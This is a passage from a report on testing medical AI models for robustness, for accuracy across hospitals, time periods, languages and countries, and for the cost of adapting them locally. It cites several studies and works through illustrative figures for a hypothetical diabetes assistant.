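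Testers can apply the same method to questions that depend on a scan or photograph by removing or replacing the image. Topol (2026) announced in June that *Nature Medicine* had published stress tests of models that work with images and text, including GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Topol, one of the researchers, listed faulty reasoning, inappropriate shortcuts and hallucinations among the failures and concluded that the models were "not ready". A shortcut that relies on the answer options can raise an examination score without helping patients, because real cases do not come with a list of options.

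For an assistant that gives free-text advice, the reverse test is closer to clinical work. The diabetes assistant's specification already includes one, the kidney function entry that reads "not documented". Testers have to check that the information is gone from the whole record, since a letter may still mention "normal renal function". They should also re-examine a reassuring result, such as a score that barely moves after half the important words are removed, as could happen in a test like Joshi's. The words may have been unnecessary, or the model may have been guessing all along.

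### Do newer models make these results obsolete?

Most of these tests used models that their makers have since replaced. Xia's results suggest that sensitivity to style in complete written cases has largely disappeared, at least in the strongest models. A 17% flip rate from a small open model is not evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra.

But size seems to matter as well as age. Xia included recent small models, but left them out of the main analysis because their answers varied so much from run to run. MedGemma 1.5 4B and Gemma 3 4B are the same size, but only MedGemma has had medical training, so comparing them is a clean test of specialisation. MedGemma was less accurate and repeated its leading diagnosis less often (in 17.8% of cases against 27.3%), which agrees with the earlier finding that specialisation brings no consistent gain in stability. Hospitals may still prefer small local models because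 patient data stay on site and each query costs little, so the results on small models are still relevant to them.

The case is less clear for the triage test. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes how the company tracks progress with HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, including whether the model recognises when somebody needs urgent care. A higher score on either benchmark would be encouraging, but it would not show whether a relative's reassurance still lowers the urgency of the advice. Rerunning the 960 responses would answer that question, and repeating this after each update would take little work compared with writing the original cases.

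### Realistic tests and stress tests

Newer models will not help if the tests are unrealistic. Chang and colleagues judged that only 11 of the 33 robustness studies in their review used plausible scenarios, while another three mixed plausible and implausible ones. Involving experts did not solve the problem, as only eight of the 19 studies that did so used plausible scenarios. Nearly all the studies tested single, isolated prompts, whereas a real diagnosis develops as new information arrives. The reviewers searched for studies up to September 2025, so their counts do not cover the most recent work.

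Their rules can be strict. Under them, MedPerturb, a 2025 dataset for comparing how clinicians and language models respond to changes that should not affect a decision, counts as implausible because it alters a core attribute of the patient, such as sex. Changing that attribute may still be the most direct way to find out whether it affects the advice. MedPerturb's comparison with clinicians is also valuable, because they too change their minds when the same case is worded differently. A model that changes its answer on 5% of cases is less worrying if a panel of doctors does so on 10% of the same cases.

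Tests with realistic changes are useful because testers can relate the results to everyday use. If a fraction p of real messages contains a certain change, and that change raises the failure rate for those messages by f, then it adds p × f to the overall rate. Suppose that 14% of messages to the diabetes assistant contain a typing error, and that such errors cause 2 extra failures per 100 messages that contain them. Typing errors then add about 0.3 failures per 100 messages overall. The same calculation for a contrived attack requires knowing how often the attack will happen.

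Stress tests are still needed because some people will try to manipulate a medical model, and because rare wordings will still occur regularly in a large service. In a service with 40 million queries a month, a wording that appears once in a million messages would appear 40 times. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* used automated attacks on MedQA and HealthBench cases and found that every model tested lacked robustness. This result shows developers which defences are weak, but it doesn't predict how often patients will get bad advice in ordinary use. For the diabetes assistant, developers should use the realistic tests to set the pass mark for launch, and the stress tests to decide which inputs to block and which to send to a clinician.

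## Does accuracy hold at another hospital or in a later year?

When a model moves to another hospital, the patients, the notes and the local habits all change at once. Similar changes happen over the years at a single hospital. These changes can make a model much less accurate. In *Model selection meets clinical semantics*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model at a Taiwanese hospital to assign diagnosis codes. It scored 3% lower on records from the same hospital three and a half years later, and 21% lower on records from a different hospital.

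### What differs from one hospital to the next

The most obvious difference is in the patients, who may be older, sicker or poorer. A model that reads text must also handle differences in how staff write. *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (Pradeepkumar, Chen and Sun, 2026) uses reports on EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) from two hospitals in Boston. Most reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital contain only a description of the recording. Those from Massachusetts General Hospital are more often divided into several sections, and some come from an epilepsy monitoring unit. Abbreviations vary too. Dai and colleagues print a sample discharge summary that uses "PH" for "past history", but in many hospitals "PH" means pulmonary hypertension.

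Diagnosis codes also reflect more than the patient's illness. According to Dai and colleagues, coding habits change with clinical guidelines, hospital policy, coder training and efforts to optimise billing.

Local practice even affects what a record contains. Suppose one clinic tests every diabetic patient's urine for protein, while another orders the test only when a doctor suspects kidney damage. A model trained at the second clinic could learn to treat the mere presence of a result as a warning sign. It would then flag every diabetic patient at the first clinic.

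Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, express this idea in two lines:

x ~ p(x | z, c)

y ~ p(y | z)

A patient's record depends on both the patient's physical state and the hospital's local practice, but the outcome depends only on the patient's physical state. A model can score well at the hospital where it was trained by relying on clues from local practice, because that practice hardly varies there. At a new hospital, those clues may disappear or mislead.

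### From a random split to a live test

In the weakest design, researchers randomly set aside some of one hospital's records for testing and train the model on the rest. Dai and colleagues did this with 125,820 discharge summaries from 2019 to 2021, keeping 10% for the test. They measured the F-score, which combines precision (the share of proposed codes that are right) with recall (the share of the right codes that the model proposes). A random split can show that a model has learned the task, but it reveals little about accuracy at other hospitals because the same staff wrote the training and test records using the same templates.

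Testing on records from the same hospital as the training data can overstate a model's accuracy even at that hospital. Almost 15% of the training summaries were near-copies of another summary with identical codes, so some test summaries probably had near-copies in the training set. Splitting by patient, as Pradeepkumar and colleagues did, at least prevents one person's records from appearing in both sets.

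A later-period split tests the model on records written after those it learned from. This shows whether performance holds when staff, forms and coding rules change at one hospital, but not which change caused any fall in the score. Dai and colleagues used records from October to December 2024, when coders were already using a prototype of the team's coding tool in their routine work. If the coders tended to accept its suggestions, the codes used as the answer key would have become more like the tool's output, and the score may be too high.

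With records from several hospitals, developers can train a model on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. This gives a first idea of how much results vary between sites. But the developers have usually cleaned all the data the same way, with access to the left-out hospital's records. A hospital outside the group may use different software or leave different fields blank.

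External validation avoids this problem if the developers fix the model before they see the new hospital's data. Its main weakness is that results from one hospital can't show how much performance varies between hospitals. Suppose the diabetes assistant loses 2, 3, 4, 6 and 15 points at five outside clinics (illustrative figures). The average loss is 6 points, but a standard 95% prediction interval for a sixth clinic runs from a gain of 10 points to a loss of 22. Five clinics are too few to predict the result at the next one precisely, and the clinic that lost 15 points deserves more attention than the average.

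The number of patients also matters. The assistant's specification allows accuracy to fall by at most 3 points at a clinic with older patients. If testers mark 500 patients' cases right or wrong and 85% are right, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points either way. Even if the score were the same as the home clinic's, testers could not quite rule out a loss above the limit. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes about 4,900 patients.

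The strongest of these designs is prospective. Testers fix the model and run it on new patients as they arrive, before anybody knows the outcome. Old records include late laboratory results, corrected diagnoses and letters that were not available when the decision was made. A live test would show how well the diabetes assistant works when the kidney result is still missing. In a "silent" test, staff do not see the model's answers, so the model cannot influence care or the records testers later use to judge it. This also means that a silent test cannot show whether the model helps patients.

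### A rarer disease means more false alarms

The diabetes assistant's alarm for an urgent kidney review catches 90% of the patients who need one (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 90% of the others (its specificity). As the first section showed, fewer of its alarms are right where fewer patients need the review. If p is the share of patients who need it, the share of alarms that are right is:

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

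The table applies this to 1,000 patients at each of two clinics (illustrative figures).

| | 20% need a review | 5% need a review |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 180 | 45 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 69% | 32% |
| Patients missed | 20 | 5 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Overall accuracy is 90% at both clinics, so reporting only accuracy would hide the change. At the second clinic, two out of three alarms would be false, and nurses might start to ignore them. To keep 69% of alarms correct at that clinic, the assistant would need a specificity of about 98%.

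If the frequency of the disease is the only thing that has changed, developers can correct the model's probabilities without retraining. They multiply the model's odds by the ratio of the new background odds to the old. Here the background odds fall from 0.25 (20 to 80) to about 0.053 (5 to 95), a ratio of 0.21. A predicted probability of 69% (odds of 2.25) therefore becomes 32% (odds of 0.47). The correction fails if the patients also differ in other ways, for example if kidney disease at the second clinic is milder and harder to detect.

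### Results at unseen hospitals

Dai and colleagues tested their model at Taitung MacKay Memorial Hospital, on the opposite side of Taiwan, without retraining it. They built it from BioMistral, an open medical model with 7 billion parameters. They tried to improve it in two ways, by removing near-duplicate summaries from the training data and by giving the model all five sections of each summary instead of only the discharge diagnosis. The table shows the F-scores.

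| Version | Same hospital, random split | Same hospital, late 2024 | Other hospital, 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.780 | 0.754 | about 0.57 |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.787 | 0.764 | 0.626 |
| Near-duplicates removed, all sections | 0.802 | 0.779 | 0.636 |

The best version's score fell by 0.023 on the late 2024 records and by 0.166 at the other hospital, Taitung. Time cannot explain the larger drop, because the Taitung records are closer in date to the training data than the late 2024 records are. Removing near-duplicates raised the score by 0.007 on the random split but by about 0.06 at Taitung. A developer who tested only on the random split might have decided that this step was hardly worth doing.

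Accuracy also fell on the main diagnosis, the code that matters most for payment. The best version got it right in 72.8% of the late 2024 cases and 57.3% of the Taitung cases. Older models did far worse in Taitung. BERT, a language model that predates today's chatbots, had the highest precision of any model at the home hospital in late 2024, at 0.875, but its precision in Taitung was 0.137.

Some of the loss in accuracy may come from disagreement between coders. Eleven coders in Kaohsiung and three in Taitung produced the answer keys, and differences in their habits count as model errors. Having the Kaohsiung coders recode a sample of Taitung summaries would test this. If their codes match the local ones no better than the model's do, the model has learned their habits well, and the problem is that the two hospitals code differently.

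The model in the Boston EEG study writes reports from recordings of up to three hours. Pradeepkumar and colleagues trained one version at Brigham and Women's, tested it at Massachusetts General, and compared it with a version trained at Massachusetts General. They scored the reports with ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to give credit for words with similar meanings. The last row of the table is the best result from a general model that received the patient's history but no EEG.

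| Model tested at Massachusetts General | Shared words (ROUGE-1) | Similar meaning (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at the same hospital | 0.557 | 0.870 |
| Trained at the other hospital | 0.359 | 0.802 |
| General model, no EEG | 0.304 | 0.798 |

At another hospital, the model's ROUGE-1 score, which measures shared words, was 36% lower, but its BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, was only 8% lower. Pradeepkumar and colleagues infer that the model kept much of the content of the reports and lost mainly the local reporting style. The last row makes this doubtful, because a model that was not given the EEG recording had a BERTScore of 0.798, almost as high as the transferred model's 0.802. BERTScore appears to be high here even without the recording, perhaps because EEG reports all use similar language. The transferred model kept only about 22% of its original advantage over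 the no-EEG model on ROUGE-1 and about 6% on BERTScore.

Pradeepkumar and colleagues could help settle this by repeating at Massachusetts General a check they ran at Brigham and Women's. When they gave the model another patient's recording, its ROUGE-1 score fell by 39%, so the model was clearly using the EEG there. If the same swap made little difference at Massachusetts General, the transferred model would be writing plausible reports without using the recording much. Neurologists could also check specific findings, such as which side of the brain is affected.

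### Training a model to ignore local habits

Zhang and Li tried to remove the influence of local practice during training. Their model, a small predictor with about 40 million parameters, turns each patient's record into a list of numbers, called a representation, and uses it to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days or deterioration within 48 hours. During training, a second model predicts from the representation which hospital the patient came from, and the first model is penalised when that prediction is right. A further penalty applies if the best way to predict outcomes from the representation differs between hospitals.

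Researchers trained a model on data from three hospital systems and tested it on data from a fourth. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who does not.

| | Standard training | Training to ignore local practice |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC at the training hospitals | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| AUROC at the held-out hospital | 0.819 | 0.842 |
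| Hospital guessed correctly from the representation | 72.1% | 39.7% |

The method reduced the loss at the new hospital from 0.046 to 0.025 without lowering the score at home. Some local information remained, since guessing would be right 33% of the time among three equally common hospitals and 25% among four. Pretraining the model to fill in hidden parts of records, a common approach, did not help. That version scored 0.812 at the held-out hospital, and the hospital could be identified from its representation 78.4% of the time.

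The evidence is limited to one set of four unnamed hospital systems, and Zhang and Li give no confidence intervals. Their assumption that local practice does not affect outcomes is also questionable. A hospital that discharges patients early may readmit more of them, so removing local practice from the representation could discard information that helps predict readmission. The gain is still encouraging because it appeared at a hospital left out of training. However, AUROC does not depend on how common the outcome is, so even a perfectly stable AUROC would not prevent the rise in false alarms at a clinic where the disease is rarer.

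### Stable rankings do not mean stable performance

Hospitals often want to know which of several models is best, and this can be easier to predict than how well each will score. Suppose three versions of the diabetes assistant score 88, 84 and 80 at home and 74, 70 and 66 at a new clinic (illustrative figures). The ranking is the same, but the best version scores lower at the new clinic than the worst did at home. Similarly, in Taiwan, a version of BioMistral came first in all three tests even though its score fell sharply at the second hospital.

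Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AIPatient Arena*, tested rankings on a larger set of models. They built simulated patients from the records of 437 intensive care patients in the United States. Each model played the doctor, asked one question at a time for up to 15 turns, and then gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan. GPT-5 marked the consultations on eight aspects of quality, deducting points for specific faults, and a weighted average gave an overall score out of 5.

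The researchers then repeated the test on two outside datasets without changing the prompts or the marking scheme. One contained 119 published case reports. The other came from 67 inpatients at a Chinese hospital, mostly adolescents in psychological care, whose records the researchers had translated into English. They tested only 11 of the original 12 models because Claude 4.0 Sonnet was no longer accessible.

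GPT-5.5 ranked first on all three datasets. Across the 11 models, the rank correlation with the original dataset, calculated from the published averages, is 0.94 for the case reports and 0.85 for the Chinese records (1 would mean an identical order). Some of the other models changed rank. GPT-5, for example, fell from second on the original dataset to fourth on the Chinese records.

GPT-5.5's overall score also barely changed, but some of its component scores changed a great deal.

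| GPT-5.5's score out of 5 | US intensive care | Case reports | Chinese hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.76 | 3.71 | 3.75 |
| Covering the necessary information | 2.48 | 2.58 | 1.44 |
| Following up unclear answers | 3.22 | 3.23 | 3.73 |
| Professional conduct | 4.59 | 4.59 | 4.01 |
| Diagnosis | 3.55 | 3.49 | 3.54 |
| Medication safety | 3.53 | 3.48 | 3.85 |

On the Chinese records, the model collected much less of the information it needed, but it scored higher on medication and on following up unclear answers, so its overall score stayed about the same. A hospital that looked only at the overall score would miss this decline. An average over all patients can also hide a decline in one group.

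Niu and colleagues interpret the stable rankings as evidence that their framework measures real differences between models. The rankings may also be stable partly because all three datasets used the same patient simulator, grader and rules, so a model whose style suited GPT-5 would have benefited every time. The researchers also left out records that lacked key clinical information, and translation removed the difference in language. The results are a reasonable basis for shortlisting models, but a hospital still needs to test them on local cases to decide whether the best one is good enough.

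### Does the size of the shift predict the loss?

Testing a model at every new hospital is expensive, so it would be useful to measure how different a hospital's data are and use that to predict the loss of accuracy. This would need only unlabelled records, so nobody would have to mark any answers.

Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, measured the differences between ten US hospitals with 24,179 patients in total. For each hospital, they trained a model of what its typical patients look like, then calculated how much less typical another hospital's patients appeared:

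Δ = average log-likelihood of the hospital's own patients − average log-likelihood of the other hospital's patients

Song and colleagues compared two ways of turning diagnosis and medication codes into numbers. BioBERT, an older biomedical language model, encodes each code's description by itself. Their own method adds the broader categories above the code, so that "type 2 diabetes with kidney complications" is also recorded as type 2 diabetes and as an endocrine disease. Patients whose doctors use different detailed codes for related conditions then look more alike. The average gap between the two groups was 74.06 with BioBERT and 50.77 with their method, where a value near zero means the groups look alike.

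A smaller gap doesn't prove that predictions stay more accurate across hospitals, although Song and colleagues describe it as better robustness. A method that gave every patient the same numbers would reduce the gap to zero and be useless. The missing evidence is how accurate the predictions are at the other hospitals. Ten hospitals make 90 ordered pairs, so researchers could plot the loss in accuracy against the gap for each pair to see whether the two rise together.

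Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured both how much prompts differed between settings and how much performance fell as a result, although they used general chatbot prompts instead of clinical ones. They trained small models on prompts from one period, user group or region and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o judged whether each model's answers were better than those of a model trained on data from the target setting. They measured the similarity of prompts with MAUVE, which groups texts by content and style and compares how often each group occurs in two collections. Two random samples of the same prompts scored 0.96, where 1 would mean no difference.

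| What changed | Similarity of prompts (MAUVE) | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

User groups differed least by this measure, yet the models' performance dropped almost as often between user groups as between regions, where the prompts had very little in common. In the time tests, the shift and the performance losses both grew as the gap between training and use widened. A measure of shift may therefore be useful for tracking one kind of change at one site, but not for comparing different kinds of change.

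Even this conclusion needs some caution, because in the time tests the opponent's training data also covered the earlier months, so the two models had more in common than in the other tests. The loss rate also doesn't measure how much worse the answers were. A rate of 87% could come from many small differences in style, so it doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 87%.

More fundamentally, the size of a shift cannot show whether a model is still accurate. These measures would miss a concept shift, such as NICE's new advice of February 2026, because it changes the right answers but not the inputs. Conversely, a new letterhead on every clinic letter could produce a large measured shift without affecting a single answer. Hospitals can treat a large shift as a reason to test the model properly, but a small shift does not mean that the model is safe.

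### How notes and questions change over the years

The small loss in Kaohsiung suggests that a model can stay accurate on one hospital's text for several years. But a single later test cannot show how the score changes over time, and this one may be too favourable because the coders were already using a prototype. It would be better to train versions of the model on data up to successive dates and test each one on all the later periods. If the score falls steadily, the hospital can plan regular updates. If it drops suddenly, staff can look for a cause such as new record software or a change in coding rules.

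Seegmiller and Preum used this design for 64 combinations of training and test periods between April 2023 and May 2024. In one, a model trained on data up to month 3 was tested on prompts from month 7. Against a model trained on data up to month 7, it lost 53% of comparisons and won about 30%. Later prompts tended to be longer, with more explicit instructions about format, which suggests that people had learned what chatbots could do. Users of the diabetes assistant could change in the same way. A patient might ask "can I eat bananas?" in the first month, and a year later paste in a week of glucose readings and ask for a table.

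### Answers that go out of date

Outdated medical knowledge needs a separate test because the notes and questions may not have changed. Testers can collect recommendations that changed on a known date and record both the old and the new answer. The superseded-answer rate is then:

questions that get the old answer / all questions whose answer has changed

An answer key that holds only the current answer cannot distinguish an outdated answer from an ordinary mistake. The case also has to state its date. A doctor who started a patient on metformin alone in 2024 was following the guidance of the time, but the same decision would not be right for a patient diagnosed today.

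Suppose testers ask the diabetes assistant about 200 revised recommendations. It gives the current answer to 130, the old answer to 50 and some other wrong answer to 20, so its superseded-answer rate is 25%. They also ask about 200 recommendations that have not changed, and it gets 90% right. The 10% of other wrong answers is then about what one would expect from its general error rate, and most of the remaining problem is outdated knowledge. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

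Sorting the 50 old answers by when the advice changed helps to explain them. If nearly all the changes came after the model's training data ended, the model could not have learned the new advice from that data. If many came earlier, the likely reason is that the training data contained far more text with the old advice than with the new.

The testers should then repeat the questions with the current guideline in the prompt. If the number of old answers falls from 50 to 5, giving the assistant access to up-to-date guidelines solves most of the problem. In the remaining five cases, the model followed what it had learned in training instead of the guideline in the prompt. Those cases are worth studying individually, since a clinician who knows that the assistant has the latest guideline may be less likely to check its answer.

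Recent patient records are a poor standard for scoring a later-period test, because doctors take time to adopt new guidance. Suppose that six months after the change, 40% of newly diagnosed patients for whom NICE recommends both medicines are receiving them, while the other 60% still start on metformin alone. Scored against these patients' records, an assistant that always gave the old advice would get 60%, and one that followed the new guideline would get 40%. Testers can avoid rewarding outdated advice by having clinicians mark the answers against the guideline in force on the date of each case.

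## Can the model be moved to another country, language or specialty, and at what cost?

The right answer to a clinical question can differ between countries, just as it can change with a new guideline. Suppose a Japanese hospital wants to use the diabetes assistant, which was built for England. Its patients and nurses write in Japanese, its doctors follow Japanese guidelines, and its laboratories use different units, so a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/l in an English record would be 126 mg/dl in a Japanese one.

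The hospital needs to know how well the assistant works there unchanged, which the first section calls S(target, 0), and how much it improves when staff adapt it to local practice, A(n). It needs both measures because the model that works best unchanged may not be the one that works best after adaptation.

### How well unchanged models do in other languages

*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) sorts 15 languages into three groups by how much text is available for models to learn from. Eight, including English, Chinese and Arabic, have plenty. Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali have less, and Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali have little. The study tested 13 models on truthfulness, fairness, safety, robustness and privacy, using 28,800 items built mainly from a US government health website with professional translations.

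In one comparison of languages grouped by how much text is available, performance fell, on average, as the amount of text fell. One of the clearest drops was in honesty, defined as how often a model expresses uncertainty instead of giving a wrong answer. Between the middle group and the group with the least text, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 90.7% to 84.0%, and the small model Phi-4-mini from 90.7% to 24.5%. Phi-4-mini is therefore much more likely to guess when asked a question in Somali than in a language from the middle group.

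Other results show the opposite, with models scoring as safer in languages with less text. GPT-4o-mini leaked private details in 71% of cases in the languages with the most text, but in only 46% in those with the least. A small Qwen model resisted manipulative requests 45% of the time in the languages with the most text and 70% in those with the least. Some of these better safety scores may come from poorer comprehension, since a model cannot comply with a manipulative request it doesn't understand. Testers could check this by adding harmless requests of the same form and counting the useful replies.

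Grammar can also distort the comparison. Ghosh and colleagues measured gender stereotyping by how often a model filled a blank with a neutral word such as "they". The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose a neutral word 84% of the time in the middle group and 57% in the group with the most text. But Bengali, one of the three languages in the middle group, has no gendered pronouns, which makes a neutral answer easier. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

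The size of a language gap also depends on the task. Souza, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond English Benchmarks*, collected 2,892 published case reports from Brazil and tested four models on Portuguese and English versions of each. Using the same cases in both languages keeps differences in difficulty between cases from affecting the comparison.

| Model | Correct diagnosis in Portuguese | Correct diagnosis in English |
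|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 40.1% | 52.3% |
| Sabiá-4 (Brazilian) | 43.4% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (general) | 54.1% | 61.5% |
| o3-mini (general) | 55.8% | 63.9% |

Sabiá-4's developers gave it further training in Portuguese, yet it made fewer correct diagnoses in Portuguese than either general model. Its share of correct diagnoses rose by nearly 11 percentage points with the switch to English.

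English had no clear advantage in the other three tasks, which were listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests and planning treatment. The differences were at most 2.7 points on a 100-point scale, and most favoured Portuguese. The small Portuguese lead in treatment planning depended on which language model marked the answers. A Brazilian hospital that wants help with treatment plans would therefore learn little from a language gap measured on diagnosis.

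Souza and colleagues expected tropical diseases to be harder for the models, but accuracy in Portuguese was 4 to 8 points higher on the 219 tropical cases than on the full set. They infer that the models' training data cover these diseases well. However, 71 of the cases were tuberculosis, which doctors see worldwide, so the result is weaker evidence about rare local diseases. The published reports may also have been in the training data. The researchers found that accuracy did not vary with the year of publication, but all the years they checked (2015 to 2024) were before the models' release, so this cannot rule out memorisation.

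### Why a translated test can mark a good answer wrong

Drugs, guidelines, available services and even the correct answer can differ between countries, and translation does not adjust for these differences. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) used a model to translate HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations into Japanese but kept the original marking criteria. GPT-4.1 scored 44.6 out of 100 in Japanese and 47.9 in English.

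In one conversation, for example, a patient newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes asked what to eat, and GPT-4.1 recommended protein from foods such as lean meat, tofu and natto (fermented soybeans). The criterion was to recommend more protein, to help the patient feel full, with examples such as tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. The grader failed the answer partly because it didn't mention those foods. GPT-4.1 also hadn't recommended eating more protein, so the failure was only partly cultural.

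Hisada and colleagues then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label what would fit Japanese care. It labelled 82% of the conversations as suitable without changes, but only 39% of the marking criteria. No Japanese clinician checked the labels. The 39% is probably too low, because there are only 5,000 labels for criteria, one for each conversation, so the model seems to have labelled whole rubrics rather than individual criteria. A single US hotline number in a rubric could then cause a dozen sound criteria to be labelled unsuitable.

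In a later study, *JHealthBench-L*, doctors did check the adaptation. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 search Japanese sources and draft local versions of 80 consultations. A specialist revised each draft, and two other doctors reviewed the result. The specialists had to write only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch, so the drafts saved a great deal of writing, but three doctors still had to work on every consultation. The model was good at replacing names, while the doctors were better at deciding what mattered most, splitting criteria that combined two requirements, and deleting bad criteria.

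Some changes were simple substitutions, such as Japan's emergency number, but others altered the medical content. In one criterion, the expected temporary replacement for warfarin changed from low-molecular-weight heparin to unfractionated heparin. In a case about cough syrup, changing only the drug's name to that of a Japanese product would have penalised a true statement about the product's ingredients.

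The researchers compared the local test with a plain translation of the same consultations. In one consultation, from Brazil, a user described chest pain. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly advised calling 119 for an ambulance, but the translated criteria required a Brazilian number. It scored 51 with the translated criteria and 84 with the local ones. None of the 54 answers from 18 models met the translated criterion about the emergency number, whereas 48 met the local version.

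Most of these errors did not show in the average scores. Across the 18 models, the mean score was only 2.7 points higher on the local test, and the models ranked similarly (a rank correlation of 0.82). But when the grader marked identical answers with both sets of criteria, its verdict changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% when it marked unchanged criteria again. A translated test may be good enough for shortlisting models, but developers who used it to find and fix errors would sometimes change advice that was right for Japan.

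Local clinicians can also write the questions themselves, as they did for *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for Africa. It contains 15,275 questions and answers from more than 500 contributors in 16 countries and covers 32 specialties, according to *KGARevion* (2024), which used it to test an AI agent. *KGARevion* argues that its model could not have learned the answers in training, because the material came from health systems whose data were not online. The benchmark has since become public, so newer models may well have been trained on it.

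Having local authors write the questions does not remove every difference either. The best next step for a patient in a city hospital with a CT scanner may be impossible in a rural clinic in the same country. A question for use across 16 countries should therefore state where the patient is and which tests and medicines are available.

### Ways to fit a model to a new setting

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Perspective for Adapting Generalist AI to Specialized Medical AI Applications*, describe the main ways to adapt a general model. In rough order of effort, the Japanese hospital could:

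- write instructions, such as "report glucose in mg/dl";
- add examples of local cases with good answers;
- connect the assistant to local documents, so that it retrieves the relevant guideline before it answers;
- train the model further on local or medical text.

Only further training changes the model itself. When few labelled cases are available, Wang and colleagues recommend starting with the prompt (the instructions and examples) and training the model if that doesn't work well enough. They warn that training on public medical text may add little, because a general model has probably already been trained on much of it.

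Retrieval can fail because the system finds the wrong document or because the model misuses the right one. Testers can separate the two by running the same cases three times: with no documents, with the documents the system finds, and with the correct document put in by hand. Suppose the assistant scores 70, 78 and 86. Local documents could add 16 points, but the system's search adds only 8, so the hospital should improve the search before it pays for further training.

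The Japanese study of 2026 tested the effect of further training by comparing models with and without it. Training the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on Japanese text raised its overall score by about 11 points, and its score on criteria specific to Japanese care by 17 points. The gains for the 32-billion-parameter version were about 0 and 6 points, too small to rule out chance. (A variant with an additional stage of training did show a clear gain on the Japanese criteria.)

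After further training, the 8-billion-parameter model met 38.5% of the criteria specific to Japanese care, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, a general commercial model, met 67.9%. A hospital free to use any model would probably gain more from a stronger general one, but a hospital that has to keep patient data on its own computers may be limited to smaller models, for which the extra training could be worthwhile.

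### How to read an adaptation curve

Suppose the hospital is choosing between two models for its diabetes assistant and has measured two points on each model's adaptation curve (illustrative figures).

| | No local examples | 25 local examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 78 | 8 |
| Model B | 74 | 75 | 1 |

If the hospital plans to use the model as delivered, B is better by 4 points. If staff will prepare the examples, A is better by 3 points. If both scores rose in a straight line, A would overtake B after about 15 examples, but this would probably happen sooner because the first few examples tend to help most.

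Whether those 3 points are worth the work depends on how much the hospital will use the assistant. If a specialist needs half an hour to prepare each example, 25 examples take 12.5 hours. If the score is the percentage of acceptable answers, A would give 60 more acceptable answers a year than B at a hospital with 2,000 questions a year, but only 3 more at a small clinic with 100.

The hospital also needs enough test cases to be sure that A is better. If exactly one of the two models is right in 20% of cases, it takes about 850 cases to measure the difference in their accuracy to within 3 percentage points. Testers should repeat the test with several sets of 25 examples, since one set may be unusually helpful by chance.

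Developers who publish an adaptation curve should also report how many local examples they used and how they chose them, how many hours experts spent, and how much computing the method needs, because the curve is hard to use without this information. Training is mostly a one-off expense, whereas a longer prompt adds to the cost of every answer.

Evaluators should also retest the adapted model in its original setting and report any loss of skill. If training on Japanese cases raises the score in Japan from 70 to 80 but lowers it in England from 88 to 83, the developers may have to maintain two versions. Putting local instructions and examples in the prompt avoids this problem because each hospital can use its own prompt with the same model.

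### Moving liver MRI prompts to a second hospital

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt Optimization to Multi-Dimensional Credibility Evaluation*, measured an adaptation curve at one Chinese hospital and then moved the prompts to another. A radiology report describes what the images show and ends with a conclusion that lists the diagnoses. The researchers gave models the descriptions from liver MRI reports and compared the models' conclusions with the radiologists'.

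The main score has three parts:

score = 0.4 × similarity + 0.2 × diagnoses + 0.4 × order

"Similarity" compares the model's whole text with the radiologist's conclusion. "Diagnoses" is the share of the radiologist's diagnostic terms that the model included, and "order" measures whether the most important findings come first. Similarity counts twice as much as diagnoses, so a model can raise its score considerably by copying the hospital's style.

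At the first hospital, the researchers tested prompts with up to 25 examples on 5,000 reports. All these prompts also contained detailed instructions.

| Examples in the prompt | Kimi-K2 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.7 | 70.9 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 73.7 |
| 5 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| 10 | 76.2 | 75.5 |
| 15 | 76.6 | 75.9 |
| 20 | 76.8 | 76.1 |
| 25 | 77.0 | 76.1 |

The first five examples produced more than 70% of the total gain. A prompt with 25 examples was five times as long as one with none, and the model had to process all of it for every report. Wang and colleagues recommend 10 to 15 examples. Examples can also save much of the work of writing instructions. With a brief instruction and three examples, Kimi-K2 scored 72.8, about the same as with detailed instructions and no examples.

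The researchers then tested the model on 1,009 reports from the second hospital, first with the original prompts. They next changed the terms and the list of diagnoses to match local practice, and finally replaced the examples with 25 local ones. "First diagnosis" in the table is the share of reports in which the model's leading diagnosis was right.

| Prompt at the second hospital | Marking | Kimi-K2: score | Kimi-K2: first diagnosis | DeepSeek-V3: score | DeepSeek-V3: first diagnosis |
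|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no examples | Original | 61.5 | 68.7% | 65.1 | 78.2% |
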